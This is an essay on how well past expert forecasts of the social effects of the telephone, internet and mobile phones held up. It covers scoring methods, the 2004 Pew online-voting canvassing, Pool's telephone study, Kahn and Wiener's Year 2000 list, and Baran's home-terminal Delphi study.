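# How well experts forecast the social effects of the internet and mobile phones

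## What counts as a correct forecast of a social effect

Since the early 1990s, engineers, scholars, executives and journalists have made thousands of predictions about how the internet and mobile phones would affect work, politics, families and trust, much as earlier experts did for the telephone and television. Many survive with a date, and some with a number, so anyone can now check them against events.

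A forecast that the internet will strengthen families is harder to check than a forecast of rain on Tuesday. It has no deadline and no obvious measure, and even if families did grow stronger, it would be hard to tell how much of the change the internet caused. Anyone scoring such forecasts therefore has to decide first what counts as correct.

### The technologies and their effects

Economists class the internet with steam and electricity as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. These three features come from a 1995 paper by Bresnahan and Trajtenberg. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies*, used them to compare electricity with information technology. Electricity had spread more evenly across industries, but information technology improved much faster, with prices falling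 at least 100 times as fast, and it came with a stronger surge in patents and trademarks. They caution that most technologies have each feature to some degree, so general-purpose technologies differ from others only in how strongly they show these features.

The internet easily qualifies. The United Nations agency for digital technologies, ITU (2026), estimates that about 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use it in 2026. *The internet as a general-purpose technology* (Clarke, Qiang and Xu, 2015), a World Bank study of company data, reports that firms of all sizes benefit from internet access, in both high-tech and low-tech industries.

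The case for the mobile phone is less clear. Phones have spread widely, and 王 (2026), in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*, reports from the same UN figures that 84% of people aged ten and over own one. But Clarke and colleagues found no robust link between cellular service and how well firms did, and concluded that only the internet deserved the label. The case is doubtful for phones used just to make calls, but good for smartphones. They meet the "prompts further inventions" test because developers could build on devices and networks that other people had already paid for. Apple opened its app store in July 2008 with 500 apps, and by May 2013 users had downloaded 50 billion, as Bresnahan, Davis and Yin (2015) recount in *Economic Value Creation in Mobile Applications*.

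The label "general-purpose technology" matters to a forecaster partly because, as Bresnahan and colleagues note, the industry behind such a technology may not know even its main uses at the start. It also matters because the effects come late. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the arrival of electricity in America to 1894, but productivity growth picked up only after 1915. Someone who predicted in 1894 that electricity would transform American productivity within ten years would have been right about the effect but set the date more than a decade too early.

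A first-order effect is what a technology does directly when people use it, and a second-order effect is a change in behaviour, institutions or relations that follows once many people use it. For example, a phone that carries email lets an office worker answer a colleague from the kitchen at nine in the evening, at almost no cost. This first-order effect would hold even if she owned the only such phone in the firm. Once everybody has one, people start answering in the evening, managers notice who does, and after a few years a worker who doesn't reply until morning looks slow. This spread of work into the evening is a second-order effect, which nobody decided on and the phone did not require.

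Predicting the first-order effect takes knowledge of prices, batteries and networks. Predicting the second-order effect also requires guessing how people will react to one another's reactions, and what employers and lawmakers will then do. The usual name for the field, technology forecasting, covers only the first skill. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines it as predicting the invention, timing, performance or spread of a machine or technique, which leaves out the machine's effects on people. A forecaster can therefore have a superb record on technology without ever having predicted a social effect.

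An effect that nobody intended may still have been foreseen, and if experts foresaw it, it does not belong on a list of things they missed. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1936 of "unanticipated consequences". Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) explain in *That's important, but* that "unintended consequences", now the more common phrase, also covers effects that people foresaw and did not want. Evening work looks like one such effect. Presumably nobody who built mobile email set out to lengthen the working day, but when Fox, Anderson and Rainie (2005) surveyed technology experts for *The Future of the Internet*, 56% agreed with a prediction for 2014 that the boundary between work and leisure would fade.

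### How to score a statement

Five steps turn an old prediction into a result.

1. Fix the wording and the deadline. The scorer works from the words the experts saw, not from a later paraphrase, and decides what "by 2014" means.
2. Split bundled statements. A bundled statement joins several claims, so that one can come true while another fails.
3. Choose the outcome measure, ideally before looking up the outcome. If the measure is an opinion poll, the question has to stay the same over the years, because small changes in wording can move the answers a lot.
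4. Give the verdict.
5. Compare with a baseline, meaning a simple rule such as "nothing changes" or "the trend continues". A forecaster who cannot beat the rule has shown no skill, however many forecasts came true.

A predicted event gets one of four verdicts: happened, happened in part, did not happen, or cannot be judged. A lenient scorer could apply "happened in part" to almost any miss, so it is reserved for events that arrived on time but fell short of the stated size or reached only some of the people the forecaster had in mind. An event that arrived five years late does not qualify. "Cannot be judged" covers wording too vague to test, outcomes that nobody measured, and claims about causes that the evidence cannot settle.

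People often judge forecasts without comparing them to a baseline. Anyone in 2004 could have correctly predicted that more people would be online in 2014 just by extending the existing trend.

### A worked example: online voting by 2014

The statements that Fox and colleagues put to experts came from the Pew Internet & American Life Project, a research group in Washington. In the autumn of 2004, the group emailed just under 1,000 people and asked them to pass the invitation on; 1,286 people replied. This kind of survey, in which invited experts choose whether to answer, is called a canvassing, and its percentages describe only the people who replied.

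One statement was that by 2014 "network security concerns will be solved", "more than half of American votes will be cast online", and turnout would rise as a result. Of the respondents, 32% agreed, 35% disagreed, 15% challenged the statement itself, and 18% gave no answer.

The forecast's deadline, "by 2014," might mean the presidential election of 2012 or the congressional elections of November 2014. We use the later date because it gives the forecast more time to come true, but the verdict is the same either way.

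The forecast contains three events and a causal claim, each to be judged separately. No index measures how "solved" a concern is, but security was still a leading objection to online ballots in 2014, so the first event did not happen. Mass online voting did not happen either. Americans in 2014 voted overwhelmingly on paper or on machines at polling places, and online return was open mainly to some military and overseas voters. Turnout did not rise. The fair comparison is with other years that had no presidential race, and turnout in 2014 was lower than in 2002, 2006 or 2010. The claim that online voting would raise turnout cannot be judged, because there was no mass online voting to test it.

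The panel call, meaning the side taken by more of the 1,286 respondents, was "disagree", by 35% to 32%, and it was right. But hardly any Americans voted online in 2004 either, so assuming that nothing would change would have led to the same answer without a survey.

It is also unclear what the panel was right about. Some respondents thought no system could ever be secure. Another argued that voting from home destroys the secret ballot and allows coercion. The writer Douglas Rushkoff suspected that people would value voting less if they did not have to go somewhere to vote. One anonymous respondent proposed a version in which security worries persist, more than half of votes are cast online anyway, and turnout does not change. Someone with that view had good reason to tick "disagree", and a scorer would then credit them with a correct forecast even though they expected most American votes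 to be cast online by 2014.

Elon University, Pew's partner in the survey, says the questions were deliberately many-layered to spur discussion, and Fox and colleagues acknowledge that experts often agreed with one part of a statement but not another. The bundling produced lively comments but made agreement hard to interpret, because several claims are less likely to all be true than any one of them. Suppose an expert thought there was a 70% chance that security would be solved, a 70% chance that votes would then move online, and a 70% chance that turnout would then rise. The chance of all three would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the expert should disagree with the statement despite being optimistic about every step.

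### Why 32% agreement is not a 32% chance

The 32% is the share of respondents who agreed with the prediction, not the probability the panel assigned to it. Each respondent picked a side, so someone 51% sure counts the same as someone who is certain. If a hundred experts each raised their estimate of an event's probability from 40% to 60%, the share agreeing that it will happen would go from 0% to 100%.

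It is also hard to tell from the split between agreement and disagreement how likely respondents thought the outcome was. Of every 100 respondents, 67 chose a side, with 32 agreeing and 35 disagreeing. If they all chose the side they thought more likely, those who agreed gave the outcome a probability between 50% and 100%, and those who disagreed gave it one between 0% and 50%. The average across the 67 could then be anywhere from 24% to 74%, and the published figures cannot narrow that range.

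This matters because the standard way of marking forecasts needs a real probability. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome set at 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a fully confident but wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their scores. The scores below treat the share who agreed as if it were a probability, with the outcome set at 0.

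| Who counts | Share agreeing | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who took part | 32% | 0.10 |
| Everyone who answered, challengers included | 39% | 0.15 |
| Only those who took a side | 48% | 0.23 |

The panel looks well informed by the first figure but barely better than a coin flip by the last. The experts' answers are the same in every row, and only the scorer's treatment of the 33% of respondents who challenged the statement or left it blank differs. Perversely, under the top row's method, the panel's score would have improved if more experts had skipped the question out of fatigue, because the share agreeing would have fallen. If the true average belief was anywhere between 24% and 74%, the true score is anywhere between 0.06 and 0.55. A forecaster who assumed nothing would change and gave the statement a 2% chance would have scored 0.0004.

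A Brier score calculated from agreement shares is at best an illustration, because it uses those shares as confidence levels that nobody stated. The panel call and the verdict are cruder, but they don't require that assumption.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Testing calibration takes many forecasts with stated probabilities. If someone gave online voting a 32% chance, we can't tell from the 2014 election alone whether that person was well calibrated. With agreement shares, a scorer can answer only a weaker question, whether the statements that drew more agreement came true more often than those that drew less.

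### Distortions in the record

Good scoring rules do not help much if the surviving forecasts are unrepresentative, and archives mostly contain forecasts that somebody thought worth printing. Before the 2004 survey, a class taught by Anderson searched government documents, conference proceedings, newsletters and the business press for predictions made between 1990 and 1995, and logged more than 4,000 from more than 1,000 people. "Email will be handy and most of life will go on as before" was a reasonable forecast in 1993, but a magazine was unlikely to print an article that predicted so little change. A hit rate calculated from such an archive is therefore weak evidence of what experts as a group believed.

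A canvassing partly corrects this problem, because everyone responds to the same statements and dull answers are counted along with vivid ones. But the choice of statements still favors memorable ideas. Fox and colleagues drew theirs from their own research and ideas recently in the news, and Elon University says the archive was also a partial inspiration. An effect that nobody was discussing in 2004 was unlikely to become a statement, and without a statement the panel had no forecast to get right or wrong.

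The scorer also knows how things turned out, which makes vague words look precise and makes the measure that gives a satisfying verdict look like the natural one. One comment on online voting predicted that virtual communities would exercise "episodic political power ... like a swarm of angry bees". The comment gives no date, measure or size. It looks uncannily accurate to a reader in 2026, but a reader who had lived through two quiet decades online would have passed over it. It helps to fix the wording and the measure before scoring, and to have two people score separately. Neither removes the bias completely, because anyone scoring these forecasts today already knows what happened over the last twenty years.

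Finally, a forecast can change what happens. Early in 2004 the US Defense Department dropped a plan to let military and overseas voters cast ballots online that November, after four computer scientists warned that it could not be made secure. Warnings like theirs surely contributed to the verdict "did not happen" ten years later, though nobody can say how much. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts, as when a confident forecast of growth attracts the investment that produces the growth. The National Research Council judges a forecast successful if the decisions that follow from it turn out better than they would have without it. That is a sensible standard for a government department buying advice, but it differs from accuracy, because a warning that people heed can lead to better decisions and still turn out to be inaccurate.

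### When the cause is in dispute

Most statements about social effects include a cause: turnout will rise because people vote online, or trust will grow because people have more contacts. It may be easy to check whether turnout or trust rose even when it isn't possible to establish why.

Several of the 2004 respondents saw the difficulty of attributing social change to the internet. Jorge Reina Schement, who directed an institute for information policy at Penn State University, expected Americans to go on polarising, but because of a clash of values that the internet would only contribute to. Someone who thought the internet was the cause would also have predicted polarisation, so counting polarised voters could not show which of them was right about the cause. Another respondent rejected the idea that the internet "brings" change to institutions, because institutions also shape and develop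 the internet.

It is most practical to score the event and the cause separately. If the event did not occur, the forecast failed and the cause needs no scoring. If it did occur, the causal part is scored "happened" only when a comparison supports it, such as one between towns that got fast connections early and similar towns that got them years later. Otherwise it is scored "cannot be judged", even when the event itself is beyond doubt. Such comparisons get scarcer as the technology spreads. 王 reports that 93% of people in high-income countries now use the internet, and the few who do not are a poor guide to how everyone else would have lived without it.

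## Forecasts about the telephone and the inventions of the twentieth century

Experts made confident claims about the telephone's social effects a century before anyone surveyed experts about the internet, and enough time has passed to check those claims. For the telephone's centenary in 1976, Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), examined who had foreseen its effects. He published the full study in 1983 as *Forecasting the Telephone*. He and his students searched what inventors, telephone executives, journalists, reformers and scholars had written between Bell's patent of 1876 and the Second World War, and found 186 predictions spread over 65 years.

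Book and Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, who later applied Pool's procedure to 244 statements about the internet, describe it as three steps. The researcher records who made the prediction, then the area of life it concerned, then its type:

- Type A: people will use the telephone in manner x.
- Type B: people will use the telephone in manner x, and society will change in manner y.
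- Type C: once telephones are in wide use, society will change in manner x.
- Type D: anything else.

Type A predictions cover uses, which are mostly first-order effects, while types B and C cover second-order effects. A type B prediction is more useful to a scorer than a type C one because it includes a mechanism. For example, a type B prediction might be that farmers will ring the market for prices and therefore stop selling too cheaply. If farm prices don't improve, a scorer can check whether farmers made the calls. A type C prediction, such as that the telephone will civilise the countryside, has no intermediate step to check.

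### What people expected of the telephone

In March 1878 Alexander Graham Bell wrote from London to the organisers of a new telephone company there. Most telephones then came in pairs, joined by a private wire between, say, a factory and its owner's house. Bell proposed running wires from homes, shops and factories to a central office that could connect any two of them, and he expected further lines to join the central offices of different cities. Both happened. His forecast of the technology and its direct use was impressive, but the letter contains very little about how society would change.

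Others expected the telephone to become something like radio. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* recounts that Bell impressed the judges at Philadelphia's 1876 exhibition with a recitation of Hamlet's soliloquy over the wire, and that the novelist Edward Bellamy imagined people at home in slippers choosing among the day's entertainments in every city. In Budapest, Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper in 1893 that offered news, stock prices, reports from Parliament and evening concerts, and eventually had more than six thousand subscribers. A few thousand subscribers in one city are too few to count as "happened in part", so the verdict on the telephone as a broadcasting medium is "did not happen". Bellamy was right that people would want to stay home and listen to concerts there, but wrong about the device they would use. A scorer who ignored the device would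 call his forecast one of the best social forecasts of the century.

Journalists and reformers predicted that the telephone would defeat crime because witnesses could call the police at once. Neither the developers of the telephone system nor experts in law enforcement made this claim. The prediction was wrong. The police heard about burglaries sooner, but criminals could use telephones too. In the 1920s Roy Olmstead ran a large bootlegging business in Seattle by phone, and federal agents built their case against him by tapping the lines.

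Some people had worried about that kind of eavesdropping. Rayman, who has collected the questions that academics and commentators asked about the telephone, lists government listening, salesmen reaching into the home, and people using the phone to conceal affairs. The first two happened. Americans got so many sales calls that the government opened a national do-not-call list in 2003. Nobody kept count of affairs, so we cannot judge whether the telephone made them easier to hide. Many of the other questions raised opposite possibilities, such as that the telephone might reduce class barriers or reinforce them. People who raise both possibilities have not made a forecast, even though they will look prescient later.

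One of the hopes on Rayman's list was that the telephone would bring remote farmers into society. Farmers took it up eagerly, often stringing the wire themselves, and by 1920 about 39% of American farms had one. By 1940 only 25% did. Farm incomes had collapsed in between, and the car and the radio offered other relief from isolation. "Happened in part" seems a fair score, but the score depends on the year of measurement. Someone scoring the forecast in 1920 might well have written "happened", because few people then would have guessed that farmers would give up telephones they already had.

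The forecasts about cities are even harder to assess. According to Rayman, experts on urban politics argued as early as 1902 that the telephone had made skyscrapers possible, because a tall office building would otherwise have needed many messengers. H. G. Wells, by contrast, predicted in *Anticipations* (1901) that transport and communications, including the telephone, would let the great cities spread out so far that by 2000 most of southern England could be a suburb of London.

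Forecasts that the telephone would concentrate cities and forecasts that it would disperse them were both right, at different times. Pool (1980), in *Communications Technology and Land Use*, describes how the telephone at first let firms separate their offices from their factories and gather the offices downtown. By the middle of the century, when almost everyone had a telephone, firms and families used it to move away from the centre. Moss, reviewing later research on cities and telecommunications, likewise concludes that the technology can concentrate or disperse economic activity. A forecast of concentration would therefore be scored "happened" in 1910 and "did not happen" in 1960. We cannot judge whether the telephone caused the change in either period, because lifts and steel frames arrived along with the first telephones, and cars and motorways along with the later ones.

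The telephone's effects on work are also hard to separate from the car's. A 1920s text reprinted by NC Anchor, a North Carolina history site, praised the telephone for making labour "fluid". It described village carpenters taking jobs over a wide area, city men working in villages, and managers running larger undertakings. It showed little concern about villages becoming satellites of the cities, as many did. But the carpenters "motor home at night", so their wider range of work probably depended on the car as well as the telephone.

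### Who forecast the telephone well, and how

Book and Frontani report that Pool found the best forecasts came from people who considered the technology and the market together. Most of the predictions touched on economics, but few analyzed the market, meaning who would pay for a telephone, how much, and what they would stop buying. Historians and social scientists produced very few significant forecasts.

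The people who misjudged the telephone at the start fit this explanation well. Elisha Gray, a rival inventor who reached the patent office within hours of Bell, knew the technology as well as anyone. In 1875 he told his lawyer that the "talking telegraph" was scientifically interesting but had no commercial value "at present". William Orton, the president of Western Union, knew the market for messages better than anyone. According to American Heritage, his company had more than seven thousand telegraph offices and 185,000 miles of wire in 1876, and carried nearly 20 million messages a year, four times as many as a decade earlier. He turned down Bell's patents at $100,000 and is said to have called the telephone an electrical toy. Bell showed both kinds of knowledge in his 1878 letter, which described the exchange and the households and shops that would pay to be on it.

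Stories like Orton's need some care, because people repeat them for being funny and a collection of failed forecasts doesn't show what share of all forecasts failed. Some of the stories are also false. Caslon Analytics' *forecasting*, a web guide that lists dozens of them, also corrects some. The head of the US patent office never announced that everything had been invented, and IBM denies that Thomas Watson predicted a world market for five computers. IBM says the story is a garbled version of a remark about a sales tour on which the company hoped for five orders and got 18.

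A more serious problem for Pool's explanation is that his good forecasters ran the telephone business. If Bell predicts exchanges and his company then builds them, his forecast succeeds partly because he carried out a plan. The journalists who predicted the end of crime could not bring it about. Pool knew his verdicts were uncertain, and wrote that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction".

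How customers used the telephone is a better test, because companies could not simply decide it. Working from American telephone advertising, the sociologist Claude Fischer (1990) found that promoters saw the telephone as the direct descendant of the telegraph and assumed that people would use it in the same way, for practical messages. They did not intend it for gossip, but customers gossiped on it despite the industry's resistance and made it a way to socialize.

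Fischer's book *America Calling* (1992) covers the years up to 1940. It draws on company data, advertisements, voter and census records, and case studies of three towns in northern California, and compares the telephone with the car throughout. Reed (2000), in *Book Review*, finds the sampling questionable in places but the main argument well supported. Companies marketed the telephone as a practical tool until the 1920s, and changed their marketing once they realised that more Americans were buying cars than telephones.

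The telephone companies' record weakens Pool's case for combining technical and market analysis. They had the engineers, price lists and customers to do that analysis well, and by the 1920s they had been connecting calls for over forty years, but they still misjudged why people wanted a telephone at home. Pool's rule seems to hold for predicting what gets built and who can afford it. It is much weaker for predicting how people will use a technology once they have it, and second-order effects begin with that use.

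Fischer also concluded that Americans mostly used the telephone to pursue more vigorously the lives they already led, contrary to the fear that it would destroy local community in favour of distant relationships. Malcolm Willey and Stuart Rice had argued something similar in 1933, in work for President Hoover's committee on social trends, where they described the telephone as a replacement for conversation over the back fence. The predicted loss of community did not happen, at least not because of the telephone. The forecasters had wrongly assumed that a device able to reach across a continent would mainly carry long-distance calls.

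### Half a century of American predictions

Pool's findings might apply only to the telephone. Wise (1976) studied technology more generally in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*. He compared predictions that Americans made during those fifty years, about both technological changes and their effects, with what had happened by the 1970s.

Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were in the process of coming true. Counting the second group as successes is generous, and stricter scoring could only have lowered the figure. Wise would count a prediction made in 1900 and still coming true in 1976 as a success, whereas under the verdict scale used for the online voting case, an event that misses its deadline is scored as not having happened.

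Even a competent forecaster can be right less than half the time. In *What Next?*, Etheredge (1997) recalls Pool's example of an analyst who faces three possible outcomes, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The analyst should predict the third, but also that this forecast will probably be wrong, because there is a 0.6 chance of one of the others. An analyst who did this perfectly for a whole career would be right 40% of the time. Announcing the third outcome as a near certainty would be a fault, but Wise's fulfilment rate cannot show how many of the Americans he studied did that.

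The accuracy of forecasts was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject. On this evidence, an electrical engineer in 1910 was no better at forecasting the future of electricity than a chemist was. Book and Frontani cite a similar result from a test in which high-school seniors were as likely as industry experts and academics to anticipate which technologies would succeed.

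This finding seems to conflict with Pool's view that the best forecasters knew something the others didn't. The two are compatible if accuracy depends on how people reason about a question rather than the field they were trained in. Gray and Orton were both experts by any ordinary standard, and presumably by Wise's. But an expert who considers only half of a problem can easily make a worse forecast than an outsider who briefly considers all of it.

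Wise also found that predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change. This is surprising, because forecasts often struggle to beat a baseline that assumes nothing will change. The most likely explanation is that people publish predictions of no change mostly when change is a real possibility, so the sample leaves out the easy ones. For example, when the radio pioneer Lee De Forest called television a commercial impossibility in 1926, other people were already working on it.

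Predictions of technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of technological change. This is to be expected, since an invention has to arrive and people have to adopt it before it can change what they do.

A good example from just after Wise's period is *The Social Effects of Aviation* (1946) by the sociologist William Ogburn, then the leading scholar of social change in America. The book covers 21 areas of life, from religion to marketing. Caslon Analytics reproduces a passage in which the sociologist Daniel Bell marvels at Ogburn's first conclusion, that aviation would probably reduce the number of births slightly. Ogburn reasoned that some families would put off having a child to afford an aircraft, as families had done to afford a car.

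Ogburn's reasoning was sensible. He identified a mechanism, relied on a precedent and predicted an effect of modest size. But the effect depended on ordinary families buying aircraft, which they never did, so it did not happen. Births meanwhile rose steeply, for reasons unrelated to aviation. Ogburn was about as careful and systematic as a forecaster could be, but he applied that care to working out what would follow if families owned aircraft, and his mistake was to assume that they would.

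### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

By the 1960s forecasting had become a profession. Its best-known practitioner was Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND, a research institute set up for the US Air Force, before co-founding the Hudson Institute. In 1967 Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred innovations they considered "very likely" to arrive before the century ended.

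Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, scored the list once the century was over. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, gives the details. Eight experts from a range of scientific fields, some industrial and some academic, independently rated every forecast on a five-point scale:

1. "Bingo": a truly remarkable prediction that has come true.
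2. "Okay": a good prediction that has come true.
3. "Not Yet": it might still happen.
4. "Oops": just wrong.
5. "What?": as in, what were they thinking?

A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% passed. These were the four best and four worst:

| Best rated | Worst rated |
|---|---|
| Inexpensive, high-capacity communication, from local to worldwide | Human hibernation for months or years |
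| Pervasive business use of computers | Nuclear explosives for excavation, mining and power |
| Direct satellite broadcasts to homes | Inexpensive, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence |
| Many applications for lasers | Human hibernation for hours or days |

Averaging ratings on this scale can give odd results. If four judges say "Bingo" and four say "Not Yet", the average is exactly 2 and the forecast passes, although half the panel thinks it hasn't happened. If seven judges say "Okay" and one says "Not Yet", the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails, although seven of the eight think it came true. Muehlhauser notes that such averages are technically improper but doubts that they change the overall picture much. The judges also differed widely in how many forecasts they thought had come true. They agreed more about satellite broadcasts, where the wording is plain, than about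 "new techniques for keeping physically fit", where it is vague.

The share of correct forecasts, 45% overall, differed greatly between fields. The Bell Labs summary of *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) lists nine fields, including health, materials, defence, aerospace, the environment and "lifestyle". About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with no more than about 50% in any other field.

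Albright's explanation is that computing and communication showed sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost, which were already visible in 1967. The trends also reinforced themselves, because greater capability made more complex applications possible and lower costs let more people experiment and contribute improvements.

A forecaster in 1967 could be badly wrong about how fast computing would get cheaper and still be right that business use of computers would be pervasive by 2000. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows about 90,000-fold over those 33 years. If it doubles every three years, it grows about 2,000-fold. Either gain is enough to turn a machine that only large firms could afford in 1967 into one that a corner shop can buy.

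Forecasters had no such curve to extend for human hibernation, which needed a discovery, and discoveries don't come at a steady rate. The nuclear excavation forecast failed because forecasters misjudged society. The explosives existed and the United States had already dug craters with them, but fallout, a treaty, doubtful economics and public opposition to making harbours with hydrogen bombs stopped the technology from being adopted.

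The success in computing should not be credited entirely to Kahn and Wiener's insight, because someone who simply assumed that existing trends would continue might also have scored well in that field. Muehlhauser points out that nobody in 1967 polled other experts on the same hundred items, so there is no way to tell how obvious each one looked at the time.

### How sure were Kahn and Wiener?

Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible person could argue "a great likelihood" of each item on their list arriving before 2000. They added that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". If they meant that 90 to 95 of the hundred items would come true, and about 45 did, they were very overconfident. Muehlhauser considers this worse than the typical overconfidence of untrained people answering general-knowledge questions.

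Kahn and Wiener may have meant something weaker, since agreeing that an innovation is very likely is different from expecting 95% of such innovations to arrive. They also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser finds evidence of what they meant in the book's second list, of 25 innovations they thought "substantially less likely". They described these as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If everything on the second list is less likely than everything on the first, each of the first hundred must have had a probability above 83%.

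Kahn and Wiener's Brier score depends heavily on how their wording is interpreted. Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50% earns 0.25. If they gave every item 90%, the 45 successes would each score 0.01 and the 55 failures would each score 0.81, for an average of 0.45. If "a great likelihood" meant only 65%, a much more lenient reading, the average would be about 0.29, which is still worse than giving every item 50%. These scores are illustrative, since Kahn and Wiener gave no probability for any single item on the main list, but the forecasts look well calibrated only under a very lenient interpretation.

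Kahn and Wiener were surprisingly sure of their particular forecasts, given that they explained the difficulty of forecasting better than most of their critics did. They warned that precise predictions more than five or ten years ahead are usually too uncertain to guide policy. They also observed that broad, long-term trends are much easier to project than sequences of unique events, and Albright drew a similar lesson from their results 35 years later.

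The hundred forecasts are of limited use for social effects because they list innovations, and Albright's 80% measures only how well they predicted technology. "Pervasive business use of computers" is about as close as the best-rated items come to human behaviour, and it leaves open whether offices would employ more clerks or fewer, whether their work would become duller, and whether their hours would change. Kahn and Wiener were also right about cheap worldwide communication. Someone who believed them in 1967 would have known that people in 2000 could talk to almost anyone, but would have had no idea how that would affect friendship or politics.

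### Asking the wrong questions

In 1964, three years before *The Year 2000*, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer asked experts in several fields, in a RAND study, which developments they expected and when. They used what became known as the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. This lets the experts learn from one another without being swayed by the most outspoken.

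In *Asking the wrong questions*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans discusses the panel's results for "automation", the period's word for much of what we call computing. He gives the panel credit for air traffic control, automated subway trains and computerised taxation, which all arrived more or less as predicted. But he was struck by how often the panel got the order wrong, putting hard problems decades before easy ones. The experts thought it might take until 2020 to send a newspaper to the home by fax, and that centralised wiretapping would take until 2030 or never come. Yet they expected automatic doctors, household robots, machine translation and radar implants for the blind to be working by 1990, and a machine to score at genius level on IQ tests by 2000.

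Most of these forecasts got the timing wrong, in both directions. Machine translation good enough for everyday use came about twenty years later than forecast, while mass surveillance of communications was in operation well before the forecast date of 2030. Evans also makes fun of the forecast of automated driving by 2020, but in October of that year Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. The forecast had been made 56 years earlier, and one service in one metropolitan area is enough to count it as "happened in part".

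Evans cares less about the list's dates than about its omission of general-purpose computing, the internet and mobile phones. He thinks the panel's mistake went beyond missing a few inventions, because it treated each application as a separate machine and so asked when somebody would build a home newspaper printer. Instead, people built computers, and newspapers, translation and much else became software. Once anyone can build new applications on computers, forecasting when each device will arrive is the wrong approach.

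Another of his examples is a 1990 report by TeleGeography, a firm that studies the telecommunications industry. It correctly predicted that people would have computers at home, connected by a network, and would send data across borders. It then concluded that the volume of international telephone calls would rise, and discussed how state telephone monopolies should charge each other for them. Its mistake was to look for new uses of the telephone network, which within a couple of decades was itself a use of the internet. The early telephone companies had made much the same mistake when they looked for new uses of the telegraph.

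Evans's criticism relies partly on hindsight, since any list of questions leaves out nearly everything and a critic who knows the outcome can always find an omission. But some people were already asking about computer networks at the time of the RAND study. In 1963 J. C. R. Licklider, who ran computing research at the Pentagon, was writing to colleagues about linking computers into a general network. A broader choice of experts might have introduced the panel to the idea, though the panel would still not have known how such a network would affect newspapers.

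Evans's most telling example is his grandfather, Will Jenkins, a science-fiction writer. In 1946 Jenkins published a story about a worldwide network of computers, one of which starts giving people information it decides they should have before they ask. As a prediction of technology, the story was far ahead of anything on the RAND list. Yet in the 1950s Jenkins could not imagine why his daughter wanted a job. Evans finds the same failure of imagination in the science fiction of the time, in which all the rocket pilots are men. About a third of American women were in the labour force in 1950, and about 60% were by 2000, so anyone forecasting how families would use a home computer also had to predict who would be at home.

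## Forecasts of online life made before most homes were online

In 1970, Paul Baran began asking experts what ordinary households would do with a terminal connected to a computer. As an engineer at RAND in the early 1960s, he had worked out packet switching, the method of cutting messages into small blocks that the internet still uses. By 1970 he was at the Institute for the Future, a research organisation he had helped to found. His study avoided the fault that Evans found in RAND's automation list, which gave every application its own machine. Baran put thirty services on a single home terminal, including an index to the others.

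### Thirty services for the home

Baran used the Delphi method, as RAND's automation study had. The full list of services survives in *Pilot Study to Develop a Methodology to Forecast Canadian Demand* (1979), a review of forecasting methods written for the Canadian government by Roger W. Hough and Associates and Communications Studies and Planning. The list includes shopping from store catalogues, banking, grocery orders, access to libraries, films from a video library, restaurant menus with reservations, and a "dedicated newspaper" whose contents the reader chose in advance.

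The panel estimated a market for each service, and Baran added the estimates up. In his article *Broad-Band Interactive Communication Services to the Home* (1975), he forecast that the industry would start in about 1980 and eventually reach $20 billion a year. The title of his original report, which is in the institute's archive, covers the years 1970 to 1990, so 1990 is a fair deadline. The industry the panel expected had not developed by then. In December 1990 about one million American households subscribed to a commercial service of roughly this kind, according to Carey's *The Market for New Residential Services* (1991), and each would have had to spend $20,000 a year to bring in $20 billion.

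In the second part of *Broad-Band Interactive Communication Services to the Home*, Baran wrote that very little had happened in the four years since the survey. He thought the services could still arrive between the late 1970s and the mid-1980s, but that the government might have to set standards.

None of the services I would call typical of the list reached a mass market over a home terminal by 1990, so I give each the same verdict as the industry. Their later histories differ. People wanted films on demand very much, but in the 1980s they got them from video recorders and rental shops, and only after 2007 from a network. Web portals offered a newspaper of chosen topics in the late 1990s, and online restaurant reservations came at about the same time. The service called "paid work at home" was meant to use video and fax to replace the daily contacts of managers whose work was mostly routine.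 It arrived on a large scale in the spring of 2020, thirty years later than forecast.

The panel was good at identifying future services but poor at predicting when they would arrive. Hough and Associates blamed the Delphi method, because its panels usually consist of technical experts, who know what is feasible but not what people will pay for, and polling them several times does not supply the missing knowledge. They also noted that grouping services by subject, as Baran had, did not help, because one service in a group would catch on while the rest lagged. Elton (1991), in *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services*, added that people who become experts in a field may have a stake in its growth. The study's sponsor may have had a stake too. Hough and Associates report that the telephone company AT&T paid about $250,000 for the study. The Institute for the Future's tribute to Baran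 instead credits a grant from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, though it may be describing a different report.

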